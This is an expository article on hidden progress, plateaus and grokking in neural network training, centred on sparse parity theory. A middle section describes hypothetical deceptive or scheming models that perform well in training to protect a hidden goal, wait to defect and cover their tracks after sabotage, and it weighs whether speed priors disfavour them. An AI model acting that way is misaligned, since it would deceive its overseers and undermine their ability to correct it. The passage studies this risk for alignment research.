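# Hidden progress and late discovery of general algorithms in neural network training

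## Two explanations for algorithms that networks learn late

Neural networks that learn algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic or following a chain of instructions, often spend a long time guessing, reproducing memorised examples, or applying a simple rule that is right on only part of the data (a *heuristic*). Then, within a short stretch of training, they learn a procedure that is right on every input (a *general algorithm*). Understanding why the general algorithm comes so late would also help explain which of several possible solutions training tends to end with.

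In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave small networks lists of 50 random signs, each +1 or −1. The correct answer was the product of three of the signs, the same three every time, and the networks had to discover which three out of 19,600 possible combinations. For most of training, their error stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and then it fell steeply to zero. Almost every architecture in the study showed this pattern. The exceptions were two wide networks built from an unusual type of unit, whose error fell steadily from the start.

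Researchers call this task *sparse parity* (the product of k hidden signs out of n, with k much smaller than n) and the flat stretch a *plateau*. Halfway along the plateau, the error curve alone does not show whether the network is about to succeed or has made no progress.

### How training works

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions with adjustable numbers, its weights. The *loss* measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a batch of examples. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (this is the gradient) and moves every weight a little in the direction that helps. Barak and colleagues write the rule in its usual form:

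θ ← (1 − λ)·θ − η·∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the average loss on the batch, and η is the step size. The term λ is *weight decay*, a penalty that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A weight keeps its size only if the gradient counteracts this shrinking, so weight decay gradually removes parts of the network that do nothing to lower the loss.

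Gradient descent uses only the effect of small changes to the current weights. If a solution has several parts that lower the loss only once they are all in place, the gradient gives very little guidance toward building them.

The source of the examples also matters. Some experiments draw fresh examples at every step. Memorising them is then useless, and a plateau means that the network has no working rule yet. Other experiments go through a fixed training set many times and measure accuracy on a separate test set. A network can memorise the training set perfectly and still be at chance on the test set. *Grokking* is a jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect. On sparse parity, Barak and colleagues saw a plateau when they used fresh data, and grokking when they trained networks on a small fixed sample with weight decay. Before the jump, the network has no working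 rule in the first case but has memorised its training set in the second, so an explanation that fits one case may not fit the other.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer handles all positions of the text at once and works on the results of the layer below. In a *sequential algorithm*, each step needs the result of the step before, so the number of steps a transformer can run in one pass is at most a fixed multiple of its number of layers. A computation's *serial depth* is the number of steps that must happen one after another. A model can reach a greater serial depth by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, because each written word adds another pass through the stack. Some sequential computations also have *parallel shortcuts*. Multiplying 64 signs one after another takes 63 steps, but multiplying pairs, then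 pairs of the results, and so on takes only six rounds.

### Search difficulty or a lasting preference

Suppose a network learns to add long numbers. It can get roughly half the digits right by adding each column and ignoring carries, and every small step towards that rule lowers the loss. Carrying requires several more parts that work together, and learning only some of them may not lower the loss at all. The *search difficulty* explanation attributes the delay entirely to this difference. Search difficulty is the amount of training that a given learning method needs to find a solution, regardless of how much computation the solution takes to run. On this explanation, the network learns the heuristic first because gradient descent needs less training to find it, and once the network has found the general algorithm, it has no tendency to return to the heuristic.

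Ignoring carries also takes less computation than handling them. The rival explanation is that training may tend steadily towards solutions that need less computation, so that the network adopts the longer procedure only when the loss from the heuristic's mistakes outweighs the extra computation. If this is right, the tendency continues after the general algorithm appears, and whenever two solutions fit the data equally well, the network should shift towards the one that needs less computation.

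Both accounts predict that solutions appear in the same order, so observing that order can't show which account is right. Their predictions differ for a network that doesn't have to search for the general algorithm. An engineer could set a network's weights by hand so that it carries correctly in addition, then continue training it on sums that never need a carry. If search difficulty was the only obstacle, the network should barely change, because its loss is already low and the gradient is close to zero. If training favors solutions that use less computation, the part of the network that carries should gradually disappear.

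Weight decay could also explain this decline, since it shrinks any machinery that does not lower the loss, whether fast or slow. This suggests a mixed view, in which search difficulty explains the delay and a lasting preference for small weights or short descriptions explains what happens afterwards. The late solution may win because it does the job with smaller weights, even if it uses more layers than the memorised answers it replaces. The mixed view is a serious candidate for explaining grokking, where training often includes weight decay.

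### Four meanings of "cheap"

Claims about a preference for cheap computation are hard to assess until one knows which cost is meant. Four are in play.

Serial depth, discussed above, is one measure of a solution's complexity. A second is the total amount of work, meaning how many units are active or how many operations contribute to the answer, whether in sequence or in parallel. The third is *weight norm*, the overall size of the weights, usually calculated as the sum of their squares. Weight decay reduces this quantity. The last is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies the solution, also called Kolmogorov complexity.

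A lookup table with a million stored answers is shallow, since about twenty yes-or-no choices lead to any entry, but its description is enormous. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives a subtler example in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), using a simulation of spheres bouncing in a box. The shortest program checks every pair of spheres for a collision, which for 100 spheres means 4,950 checks at each moment. If the spheres in the training data only ever hit their near neighbours, a program that checks only neighbours does far less work, although it is longer. A bias towards short descriptions would favour the first program, which generalises, while a bias towards little work would favour the second, which fails as soon as the spheres begin to mix.

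Weight norm tracks neither depth nor work. In many common networks, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it changes the norm without changing any output, the depth, or the work. A *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Weight decay favors something closer to *parameter efficiency*, meaning how confident an output a circuit gives for a given size of its weights. A circuit can be parameter-efficient and still run through many layers.

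Total work and description length are harder to separate in a neural network than in an ordinary program. A ten-line program with a loop can run for a century, but each gate in a logic circuit computes only once, so the number of gates measures the total work and, roughly, the description length. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger classifies circuit size as a speed measure but concedes that it also contains a simplicity measure. One commenter on the post called the classification "pretty nonstandard".

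Engineers fix the architecture before training begins, and the machine then performs the same multiplications on every forward pass, that is, every run from input to output. A twelve-layer network that always answers +1 takes as long to run as one that finds and multiplies three hidden signs, so gradient descent ordinarily cannot reduce running time. One solution can require less computation than another only in the sense that it uses less of this fixed amount, either because fewer layers do necessary work or because fewer units affect the answer. Some designs do let running time vary, for instance by allowing an answer from an intermediate layer or a variable number of passes, and a designer can then penalize the network for each extra pass. Such a penalty deliberately builds in a preference for speed. The question is whether training favors faster solutions when nobody has built in that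 preference.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two ways unused computation could affect gradient descent. The extra steps may take up capacity that the network could otherwise have used to improve performance, raising its loss. Or gradient descent may favour speed independently of performance. Only the second is a preference for speed in the full sense, since the first comes from competition for capacity and should fade in a network with layers and units to spare.

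### Where the speed prior comes from

The name for such a preference is older than its use for neural networks. In Bayesian statistics a *prior* is the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general prior in the 1960s: the probability of a string of symbols x is the chance that a universal computer, fed with random bits as its program, prints something that begins with x. In symbols,

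M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p that produce x and |p| is the length of p in bits. Short programs dominate the sum. Running time does not appear in it, so a program that needs a billion years counts for as much as an equally short program that needs a second. Nor can any computer calculate M exactly.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed taking computation time into account. He first defined the Speed Prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), then published it in the 2002 conference paper that later writers usually cite. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) argues that if some machine generates the data we observe, it presumably has limited resources, so data that take very long to compute ought to be improbable. Schmidhuber postulated that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t is at most proportional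 to 1/t.

He turns the postulate into a coin-tossing procedure. A universal computer starts with an empty program and an allowance of one instruction. When it has used up its allowance, a coin toss decides whether the allowance doubles or the run ends. When it needs the next bit of its program, another toss supplies the bit, and the allowance halves. The speed prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x.

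Long programs pay twice under this procedure, since each additional bit has to come up by chance and also costs half the time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, make that explicit. They prove that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

with t(p, x) the time that program p takes to compute x. They also study a close relative with 2^(−|p|) on top, which charges for length only once. In their version a program that runs a thousand times slower breaks even if it is ten bits shorter. In Schmidhuber's original, five bits are enough. So the first speed prior was already a mixture of speed and brevity, with a good deal of weight on brevity. Time does win in the long run. As a sequence grows, the length of a program stays fixed and its running time does not, so that eventually only the fastest programs make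 a noticeable contribution.

These are theorems about an ideal predictor that ranks all possible programs. They do not imply that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights of one fixed network, has such a ranking built in.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, adopted the term "speed prior" and broadened it to mean any bias towards solutions that need less computation to run. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger uses it for a class of priors that includes mixtures of circuit size and depth, and of a program's length and running time, where running time can be the worst case over all inputs or the average over some set of them.

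### The conjecture about deceptive models

Their interest comes from a worry about deception. A deceptive model, in this literature, has its own goal and performs well in training only because it has worked out that doing so will protect that goal or bring it power later. It may behave exactly like an honest model during training, so behavioural tests are little help in telling the two apart. But the deceptive model needs more computation to produce the same behaviour, because it must first reason that it should pursue the task, while an honest model pursues it directly. A training process that favoured less computation might therefore favour honesty.

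Paul Christiano raised an early form of the question in *Open question* (2018), where he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a "daemon", a part that works towards some other goal. The obvious way to prove that it can't is to take a circuit with a daemon and construct a smaller one by removing the daemon. But the daemon may be obfuscated, meaning it is so mixed into the rest of the circuit that no efficient procedure can remove it, and this blocks the proof.

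The 2022 post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* illustrates the trade-off with three simplified designs. An honest model stores a description of the training objective and acts on it. A slow deceiver stores only a very simple goal of its own and derives the training objective each time. A fast deceiver stores both, along with a check for whether it is still in training. The fast deceiver is slightly slower and longer than the honest model. The slow deceiver can be shorter than the honest model, because its goal may be simpler than the training objective, but it always takes longer. Whether a prior favors the honest model or the slow deceiver depends on how it weights time against length.

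Carlsmith tries to quantify this. A schemer, his word for such a model, has to decide to play along with training and keep checking whether the moment to defect has come. If it also sabotages its developers, it must cover its tracks. If the decision to play along alone needs ten serial steps, in a network of 1,000 layers with fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. A schemer's simpler goal saves parameters, but a concept like honesty might take up only a millionth of the parameters in a model with a trillion of them, or 0.0001 per cent. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the gain in simplicity. He adds that both effects might easily be negligible compared with accidents such as how early the developers stop training. He admits that the calculation is rough. It also assumes that a share of computation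 and an equal share of parameters matter about equally to gradient descent, which nobody has shown.

This is why it matters whether ordinary training has a speed prior. If it does, the networks that developers already train have some protection against deception. The late arrival of general algorithms could be evidence of a speed prior, since the early heuristics often take less computation. But if the delay comes from search difficulty alone, it is not evidence of one. Deceptive reasoning might then arrive late because gradient descent has trouble finding it, but nothing would remove it once it was there. The mixed view is even more worrying, because a preference for short descriptions might favour the slow deceiver with its simple goal.

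### Objections to the conjecture

Most of the objections are in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, where Hubinger argues both sides and ends up sceptical that speed priors can solve the problem by themselves. He points out that a strong enough preference for speed produces memorisation, or programs that handle exactly as many repetitions of a loop as the training data required. A useful model also requires some preference for simplicity, and then it is no longer clear that the honest model would be favoured. The conjecture could still hold for a particular mixture of the two preferences, but no one knows how to find the right one.

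Memory weakens the argument further, because a deceptive model that can store the conclusion "do well in training" only has to do the reasoning once and can then look up the result quickly. Carlsmith replies that the decision to play along is easier to store than the answer to whether now is the time to defect, which changes with circumstances. He also notes that a stored conclusion takes up parameters, and that gradient descent might then fix the conclusion in place and discard the goal that led to it.

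The most original objection concerns models that search for algorithms internally. Finding the fastest algorithm takes longer than finding one that is good enough, so a model under pressure to be quick would use whichever algorithm its search reaches first, and that is likely to be a simple one. A preference for fast models therefore leads to a preference for simplicity in the algorithms those models find. Hubinger had made this argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), with a sketch of a proof that for tasks in which an agent acts step by step in an environment, one can construct cases where the smallest circuit is deceptive. The proof answers Christiano's question about circuits in principle, but it does not establish whether gradient descent produces models that search in this way.

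Whether *double descent* counts against speed priors depends on what those priors penalize. Double descent is the finding that, as networks grow, performance on new data can get worse around the size just large enough to fit the training set, and then improve again. Hubinger first reads this as evidence against speed priors, because picking the smallest network that fits would give the worst possible size. He then observes that the effect concerns total size, and that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth might do little harm. A commenter objects to the comparison because double descent experiments vary the width, and networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. The commenter also doubts that priors over programs are any guide to deep networks, and thinks the prior that matters is how likely a function is under the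 random weights that training starts with. That proposal is closer to an explanation based on search difficulty than to one based on a bias toward fast computation, because it concerns where training begins rather than how much computation the finished solution takes.

### What each explanation predicts

Experiments on small tasks can test these ideas more directly than arguments about future models. The table compares the explanations on five points. *Hidden progress* means that the network moves internally towards the final solution while loss and accuracy stay flat.

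| | Search difficulty | Preference for cheap running | Mixed view: preference for small weights or short descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress during the plateau | Hidden progress, slow because the gradient is weak | Little, until the heuristic's errors outweigh the extra cost | Hidden progress; weight decay may set its pace |
| Effect of easing the search | Delay shrinks or disappears | Delay largely remains, as the solution costs as much to run as before | Delay shrinks |
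| After both solutions exist | Lower loss decides; no drift back to the cheap one | Drift to the cheaper one wherever both fit | Drift to the one with smaller weights or shorter description, fast or slow |
| Survival of heuristics | As leftovers, if they do no harm | In use, wherever they give the right answer | They fade if they duplicate other weights |
| Running cost of the late solution | Higher or lower | Higher | Higher or lower, but cheaper in weights or description |

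Some rows give stronger evidence than others. Hidden progress is fairly weak evidence against a preference for algorithms that take little computation to run, because such a preference might slow the growth of a circuit that takes more computation without stopping it. But hidden progress does rule out the possibility that the network changes at random until it happens to find the answer.

Making the algorithm easier to find is a more informative test, provided the experimenter doesn't change the final computation. Training a network on simpler examples first meets this condition if the network ends with the same algorithm. Letting a model write out its intermediate steps provides intermediate targets for training, but it also changes the computation by reducing the serial depth that each forward pass must supply, so a shorter delay would be consistent with either explanation.

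The middle row is the closest to a direct test of a lasting preference, because search no longer matters once the network has both solutions. Experimenters have to keep track of weight decay in this test, for the reason shown in the carrying example. They also need to be careful with surviving heuristics, because finding one in a trained network does not prove that the network relies on it. To check, they have to disable the circuit and see whether the answers change.

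The last row gives stronger evidence in one direction than the other. If the late solution takes less computation to run than the early one, that is strong evidence against the idea that a preference for solutions needing little computation caused that particular delay. If the late solution takes more, that is much weaker evidence for the idea, because longer computations have more parts to get right and so also tend to be harder to find.

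## Why sparse parity is cheap to compute but slow to find

Sparse parity is useful for telling the two explanations apart because one can calculate both what the solution costs to run and, roughly, what it costs to find. Take a version with n = 51 inputs, of which k = 4 matter. Let x be the list of signs, S the hidden set of four positions, and y the correct answer, or label:

y = χ_S(x) = the product of x_i over all i in S

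There are 51·50·49·48/24 = 249,900 possible sets S, so about 18 bits are enough to identify the right one. Once S is known, computing the answer takes only three multiplications, even if the list has a million signs.

Few examples are needed to determine S, so the hard part is computing S from them. The parity of a wrong set matches the label of a random example half the time, so after 25 examples the chance that any of the 249,899 wrong sets still fits every label is below 1 per cent. In general, the number of examples needed to determine S grows only as k log n.

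### Near misses look like random guesses

Suppose the hidden set is {3, 8, 20, 41} and the learner guesses {3, 8, 20, 30}, which has three of the four positions right. The product of the guess's output and the label is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. In this product, the signs x₃, x₈ and x₂₀ each appear twice and cancel, because the square of a sign is 1. This leaves x₃₀·x₄₁, which is +1 as often as −1. The guess therefore matches the label exactly half the time, as it would with no correct positions.

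The same cancellation happens for every wrong set of inputs, whatever its size, a property mathematicians call orthogonality. It also means that no rule that ignores even one of the four relevant inputs can beat chance. Sparse parity therefore has no partly correct rule like adding columns without carrying, and a network's accuracy stays at chance until it combines all four inputs.

### How many questions a learner must ask

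Orthogonality implies a lower bound on the search required by learners that use only averages. In Michael Kearns's *statistical query* model, the learner never sees individual examples. It queries the average of some quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on x and y, and receives a number within a tolerance τ of the true average. Gradient descent fits this model fairly well because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples.

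Because the parities are orthogonal, any single query can respond noticeably to at most about 1/τ² of the candidate sets. For all the others, one and the same answer is within the tolerance, so that answer rules none of them out. With τ = 0.1, each query eliminates at most about 100 of the 249,900 candidates, and the learner needs around 2,500 queries. With τ = 0.01 it might manage with 25, but estimating an average that precisely takes about 10,000 examples instead of 100. As Barak and colleagues state the bound, a learner that makes T queries must satisfy

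T/τ² ≥ Ω(n^k),

where Ω means "at least a constant times". At constant tolerance, then, the number of queries grows as n^k, while the number of examples that contain the answer grows as k log n. For a fixed k this is still a polynomial in n. If k may grow along with n, no polynomial number of queries is enough.

The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, because elimination uses the exact bits of individual examples, which averaging obscures. If +1 is written as 0 and −1 as 1, the product of signs becomes a sum in which only odd or even matters. Each example is then a linear equation with 51 unknowns, one for each position, equal to 1 if the position belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Slightly more than 51 examples are usually enough to determine the solution, and elimination finds it in about n³ steps, or some 130,000 here. With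 k = 10 there would be 12.8 billion candidate sets, but elimination would need no more steps.

Elimination fails when a small, random share of the labels is wrong, because adding equations together also adds their errors. For this noisy version, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k. Barak and colleagues' networks still learned with noisy labels, so it is very unlikely that they were performing a form of elimination.

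*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether the bound applies to gradient descent depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ in the gradient. If b is much larger than (log n)/ρ², gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can. If b is below 1/(8ρ), it can imitate any learning algorithm that uses examples, including Gaussian elimination. With a rounding error of 1/1,024, this second condition holds for batches of fewer than 128 examples. Ordinary training may well meet it, so the query bound does not cover all gradient descent. But the imitation needs a network built so that its derivatives reveal the contents of individual examples. Nobody expects a standard network with random starting weights to behave like that, and for such networks the query bound remains a good guide.

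The difficulty of the search thus depends heavily on the learner, since three multiplications that are routine for one learner can require another to search through a quarter of a million candidates.

### A weak signal in the first gradient

The bound makes it puzzling that gradient descent progresses at all, since a guess with three correct positions looks no better than a random one. Barak and colleagues' answer is that the network's nonlinear units respond very slightly to products of several inputs, and that this response differs between relevant and irrelevant inputs.

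They start with a single *ReLU* neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. Set all its weights to 1 and use the loss −y·ŷ, where ŷ is the neuron's output, so that the loss falls as the output becomes more correlated with the label. The *population gradient* is the gradient averaged over all possible examples. Its entry for the weight w_i is

g_i = −E[ y · x_i · 1(x₁ + … + x_n > 0) ],

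where E stands for the average and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. That last factor is there because the neuron's output changes with its weights only while the neuron is on.

Now look at y·x_i. If input i is relevant, x_i already occurs in the label, the two copies cancel, and a product of k − 1 = 3 signs is left. If input i is irrelevant, x_i joins the others to make a product of k + 1 = 5 signs. The on/off factor is a shifted and halved version of the *majority function* Maj(x), which is +1 when most of the signs are positive and −1 when most are negative. So each entry of the gradient measures how strongly the majority correlates with a product of either three or five of its inputs. Such a correlation is called a *Fourier coefficient*. Majority treats all inputs alike, so the coefficient depends only on the number of inputs in the product. Writing M_j for the coefficient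 with j inputs gives

g_i = −½·M_(k−1) if i is relevant, and g_i = −½·M_(k+1) if it is not.

Exact formulas for these coefficients, known for decades, give M₃ ≈ −0.0023 and M₅ ≈ 0.00015 for n = 51. The gradient entries therefore have a magnitude of about 0.00115 for the four relevant weights and about 0.00007 for the other 47. The ratio is exactly (n − k)/(k − 1), or 47/3 in this example, so one step of gradient descent with a perfectly accurate gradient would move the relevant weights almost sixteen times as far as the rest. An observer could then identify the hidden set from the weights, although the neuron's predictions would not have improved.

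Barak and colleagues call the difference between the two coefficients a *Fourier gap* and prove that for majority it is at least 0.03·(n − 1)^(−(k−1)/2). The gap shrinks quickly as n or k grows, which causes the delay. On a single example, the quantity being averaged is −1, 0 or +1, with a typical fluctuation of about 0.7. Averaging over N examples divides the fluctuation by √N. Reducing it to the size of the signal in a relevant entry takes roughly 380,000 examples, and picking out the four relevant entries reliably takes several times more. In general, the number of examples needed grows as one over the square of the gap, or n^(k−1) apart from a logarithmic factor. Each example contributes to n gradient entries, so the number of averaged quantities grows as n^k, in line with the query bound.

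The number of inputs n is odd so that the vote can never be tied, and k is even because the signal would otherwise vanish. Reversing every input reverses the majority but leaves a product of an even number of signs unchanged, so the correlation between them is zero. When k is odd, k − 1 and k + 1 are both even, so there is no signal. To learn a parity of three signs, a ReLU network of this kind needs *biases*, constants added to the weighted sums, which shift the threshold and break the symmetry.

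### From one neuron to a working network

One ReLU neuron can detect the relevant inputs but cannot compute their product, while a few neurons together can. The sum of four inputs, each +1 or −1, is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and the corresponding products are +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1. The parity therefore zigzags as the sum rises, and neurons that add up the same four inputs but switch on at different thresholds can together compute this zigzag.

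Barak and colleagues prove this for two-layer ReLU networks with an even k. Each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random, which changes the signs of the gradient entries but not their sizes. The neurons come in pairs whose outputs cancel at the start. For the zigzag, the proof requires neurons whose k relevant weights all start with the same sign. When k = 4, this is one neuron in eight. For general k the share is 2^(−(k−1)), so the width has to grow roughly as 2^k but does not depend on n.

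The first training step uses a huge batch, of order n^k examples, and a weight decay of 1, which erases the initial weights and leaves only a scaled copy of the gradient. The relevant inputs then stand out in the first layer's weights. That layer stays fixed while gradient descent trains the output weights, which is a convex problem and so has no poor local minima.

In this proof the search takes place inside one enormous batch, so there is no plateau in the usual sense, which is the proof's main weakness as an account of real training. Networks also learn sparse parity with small batches, even with one example at a time. The weights then change during the search, so successive examples give estimates of slightly different gradients. The proof does not cover that case, nor does it cover starting weights drawn from a bell curve or a uniform distribution, which engineers normally use. With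 such weights, each neuron is a weighted vote whose Fourier coefficients have no simple formula. Barak and colleagues computed some of them by brute force for n = 15 and often found gaps about as large as for majority, but a proof would need lower bounds on these coefficients that mathematicians do not have. The theorem's constants are also so large that, with k = 4, it applies as written only when n exceeds half a million.

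### A plateau that can be solved exactly

To study the plateau itself, Barak and colleagues use an idealised network called a *disjoint-PolyNet*. It divides the inputs into k equal groups of n′ = n/k, takes a weighted sum within each group, and multiplies the sums:

f(x) = ⟨w₁, x_P₁⟩ · ⟨w₂, x_P₂⟩ · … · ⟨w_k, x_P_k⟩

Here x_P_i is the list of inputs in group i, w_i is the list of their weights, and the angle brackets denote the weighted sum. Each group is guaranteed to contain exactly one relevant input, which makes the task somewhat easier but leaves (n′)^k possible answers.

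The population gradient is now very simple. Every term that involves an irrelevant input averages to zero, so the irrelevant weights do not move. Let v_i be the weight on the relevant input in group i. Under gradient flow, the idealisation of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small, it obeys

dv_i/dt = the product of all the other v_j.

It follows that the squares of all the relevant weights grow at the same rate, namely twice the product of all k of them. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones remain equal, and their common value v satisfies dv/dt = v^(k−1). For k > 2 the solution is

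v(t) = (1 − (k − 2)·t)^(−1/(k−2)),

which climbs slowly and then shoots off to infinity at t = 1/(k − 2).

In a small example, the error stays constant for most of the time even though the relevant weights grow throughout. Take 52 inputs in four groups of 13. In each group, one input has the relevant weight v and the other 12 have irrelevant weights of size 1, whose combined contribution is a random even number between −12 and 12. While v is below 2, the relevant input determines the sign of its group's sum only when the other 12 cancel exactly, which happens 23 per cent of the time. The overall answer is correct only when an even number of groups are wrong, so the error is 49.9 per cent. It stays there while v doubles from 1 to 2, which takes three quarters of the time until v becomes infinite. The error then falls to 43 per cent, drops again when v passes 4, and reaches zero when v passes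 12. The growth from v = 4 to infinity takes only the last sixteenth of the time.

With larger groups the effect is more extreme. For k ≥ 3, Barak and colleagues prove that the fraction of the time to success that the network spends above 49 per cent error is at least

1 − O((n′)^(1−k/2)),

where O(…) is a quantity at most proportional to the expression in brackets. With four groups of 1,000 inputs, that fraction is over 99 per cent. So steady growth in the weights is enough to produce a long plateau and a sudden drop. The network does not need to stumble on the answer by luck, and the equations contain nothing random after the start.

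The result requires the product of the relevant starting weights to be positive, which happens half the time if the weights start at ±1 at random. Otherwise the same equations shrink the relevant weights towards zero, where the gradient vanishes. A further theorem covers ordinary gradient descent at any batch size, including 1, if the step size follows a special schedule. It guarantees success within about (n′)^(2k−1) steps, but this exponent is nearly twice that of the query bound, and the network has the right product structure built in. The theorem for ReLU networks assumes a more realistic design but much less realistic batch sizes. Neither theorem explains the plateau of a standard network trained in the standard way, although both involve the same mechanism.

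### Plateaus in other tasks

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory that extends beyond parity, to two-layer networks whose weights start out very small. A *saddle point* is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to a lower loss. Gradient descent becomes very slow near such a point. In this theory, training moves from one saddle point to the next, and each move adds to what the network can do.

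At any moment some neurons are active and the rest are dormant, with weights so small that they hardly affect the output. Let r(x) be the residual, the part of the right answer that the active neurons fail to supply, and let f_i(x) be the contribution of dormant neuron i. The neuron's *utility* is the correlation between the two:

U_i = E[ f_i(x) · r(x) ]

During a plateau each dormant neuron turns towards a direction in which its utility is higher. It also grows, but much more slowly. If θ is the list of its weights and ‖θ‖ their overall size, then

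d‖θ‖/dt = η · κ · ‖θ‖^(κ−1) · U,

with U measured for weights rescaled to size 1, η setting the speed of training, and κ ≥ 2 the power of ‖θ‖ with which a tiny neuron's contribution grows. The first neuron to reach a size of about 1 becomes active. The active neurons then jointly minimise the loss, which drops sharply, and the remaining dormant neurons start again with a new residual.

The theory also predicts how long a plateau lasts. A neuron becomes active when its accumulated utility reaches a threshold that depends on κ and on its starting size. For a starting size of 0.01, the threshold is about 4.6 if κ = 2, 99 if κ = 3 and 5,000 if κ = 4. The plateau is therefore longer when more weights have to multiply together to produce any output. The disjoint-PolyNet equation dv/dt = v^(k−1) has the same form, with k in place of κ. At the start of training on parity, the residual is the label,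 so the utility is the same correlation that Barak and colleagues differentiate to find their Fourier gap, and a weak correlation means a long plateau.

Kunin and colleagues apply the theory to *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face with p hours. Their network receives each number as a shifted copy of one template, which is a sum of waves. In one experiment with p = 20, the template contained three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in order from strongest to weakest. The theory predicts this order because the highest utility a neuron can reach grows as the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength reduces that utility to one eighth. Six hidden neurons are enough to handle any one of the waves, weak or strong. The network learns a weak wave later because its signal is weaker, although the wave takes no more computation to handle.

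The general theory rests partly on experiment. Kunin and colleagues' proof that their procedure matches gradient flow covers only *diagonal linear networks*, very simple networks in which each input has its own pair of weights, and only in the limit where the starting weights approach zero. In the other settings they tested, the procedure's predictions agree well with simulations. They also note that many real loss curves have no visible steps. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proving that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

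Some evidence on depth also comes from *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026), which analyses *tree tensor networks*. These networks combine inputs along the branches of a tree by operations that are linear in each branch separately, and they can compute parity by passing only two numbers along each branch. Parity is hard to learn, but Furman and colleagues prove that none of the solutions that keep their weights as small as possible is a *local minimum*, a point where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. They also prove that from any imperfect setting of the weights, some path reaches a lower loss without ever raising it. They checked the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

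The loss is extremely flat around the half-learned solution to parity. For a parity of n inputs, this solution is a saddle point of order at least n/2, so a small step of length ε lowers the loss by at most roughly ε^(n/2). With 20 inputs and a step of 0.1, that is about one part in ten billion. Some directions do lower the loss, but the gradient barely indicates them. These results describe the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes across it, so they show how flatness could cause the delay but don't prove that it does in an ordinary network.

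### Closing in on the lower bound

Barak and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks needs about n^(k+1) examples in total. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to about n^(k−1), again with a width that depends only on k. For n = 51 and k = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples falls from 345 million to 133,000. The method, *sign gradient descent*, moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient, and ignores gradient entries below a threshold. The relevant weights therefore grow at full speed even when their signal is weak, and most of the noise is removed. Since every example yields n gradient entries for each neuron, the total number of queries is about n^k, which matches the theoretical lower bound. However, each unit in the network raises its weighted sum to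 the power k, so the design is already suited to parities of k bits.

Learners can also trade one resource for another. An earlier method that Kou and colleagues include in their comparison needs only about n examples, but its width and its number of training steps grow exponentially with n. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, describe a trade-off of this sort between width and precision. They measure a network's *effective width*, roughly the number of truly different functions that its neurons compute, so that a thousand near-identical neurons count as one. Once the hidden set is known, a width proportional to k is enough to represent the parity, whatever n may be. To discover the set from gradients with an error of up to τ, the network needs an effective width of about n^(k−1)·τ². If the error shrinks with the number of examples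 N in the usual way, so that τ² is about 1/N, then

N × effective width ≈ n^(k−1),

up to logarithmic factors. Ten times as many examples allow a tenth of the diversity.

The width result holds for two-layer networks whose first layer stays unchanged when they receive a zero gradient, and it ignores the signs of weights when counting distinct neurons. Treating precision as training time is a further assumption, because the weights change as examples accumulate. Singh and colleagues tested it on parities of three inputs out of 5 to 11, and the total effective width used during training grew roughly as n², as predicted. These problems are tiny, but the theoretical separation does not depend on them. The 51-input example suggests that training can need far more resources to find a solution than the solution needs afterwards, and the separation quantifies this difference.

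### Running cost cannot account for this delay

The derivations above produce the whole plateau without assuming that the network prefers solutions requiring less computation. The disjoint-PolyNet equations contain only the gradient of the loss, with no penalty on computation and no weight decay, and the error still stays near 50 per cent for most of the run. Such a preference could in principle also delay learning here, since always answering +1 takes even less computation than three multiplications.

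The delay can also grow when the solution takes no more computation to run. Going from 51 inputs to 101 leaves the number of multiplications at three and the serial depth unchanged. The shortest description of the hidden set grows from 18 bits to 22, while the number of examples needed to read the set from the gradient, which grows as n^(k−1), rises almost eightfold. A preference for shallow circuits or few operations would predict no change in the delay, and it is hard to see how four extra bits of description could have such an effect. The role of weight norm is less clear because the relevant weights in the disjoint-PolyNet have to grow before the network succeeds, and weight decay would hold them back. Weight decay could therefore lengthen a plateau in practice, but a plateau can occur without it.

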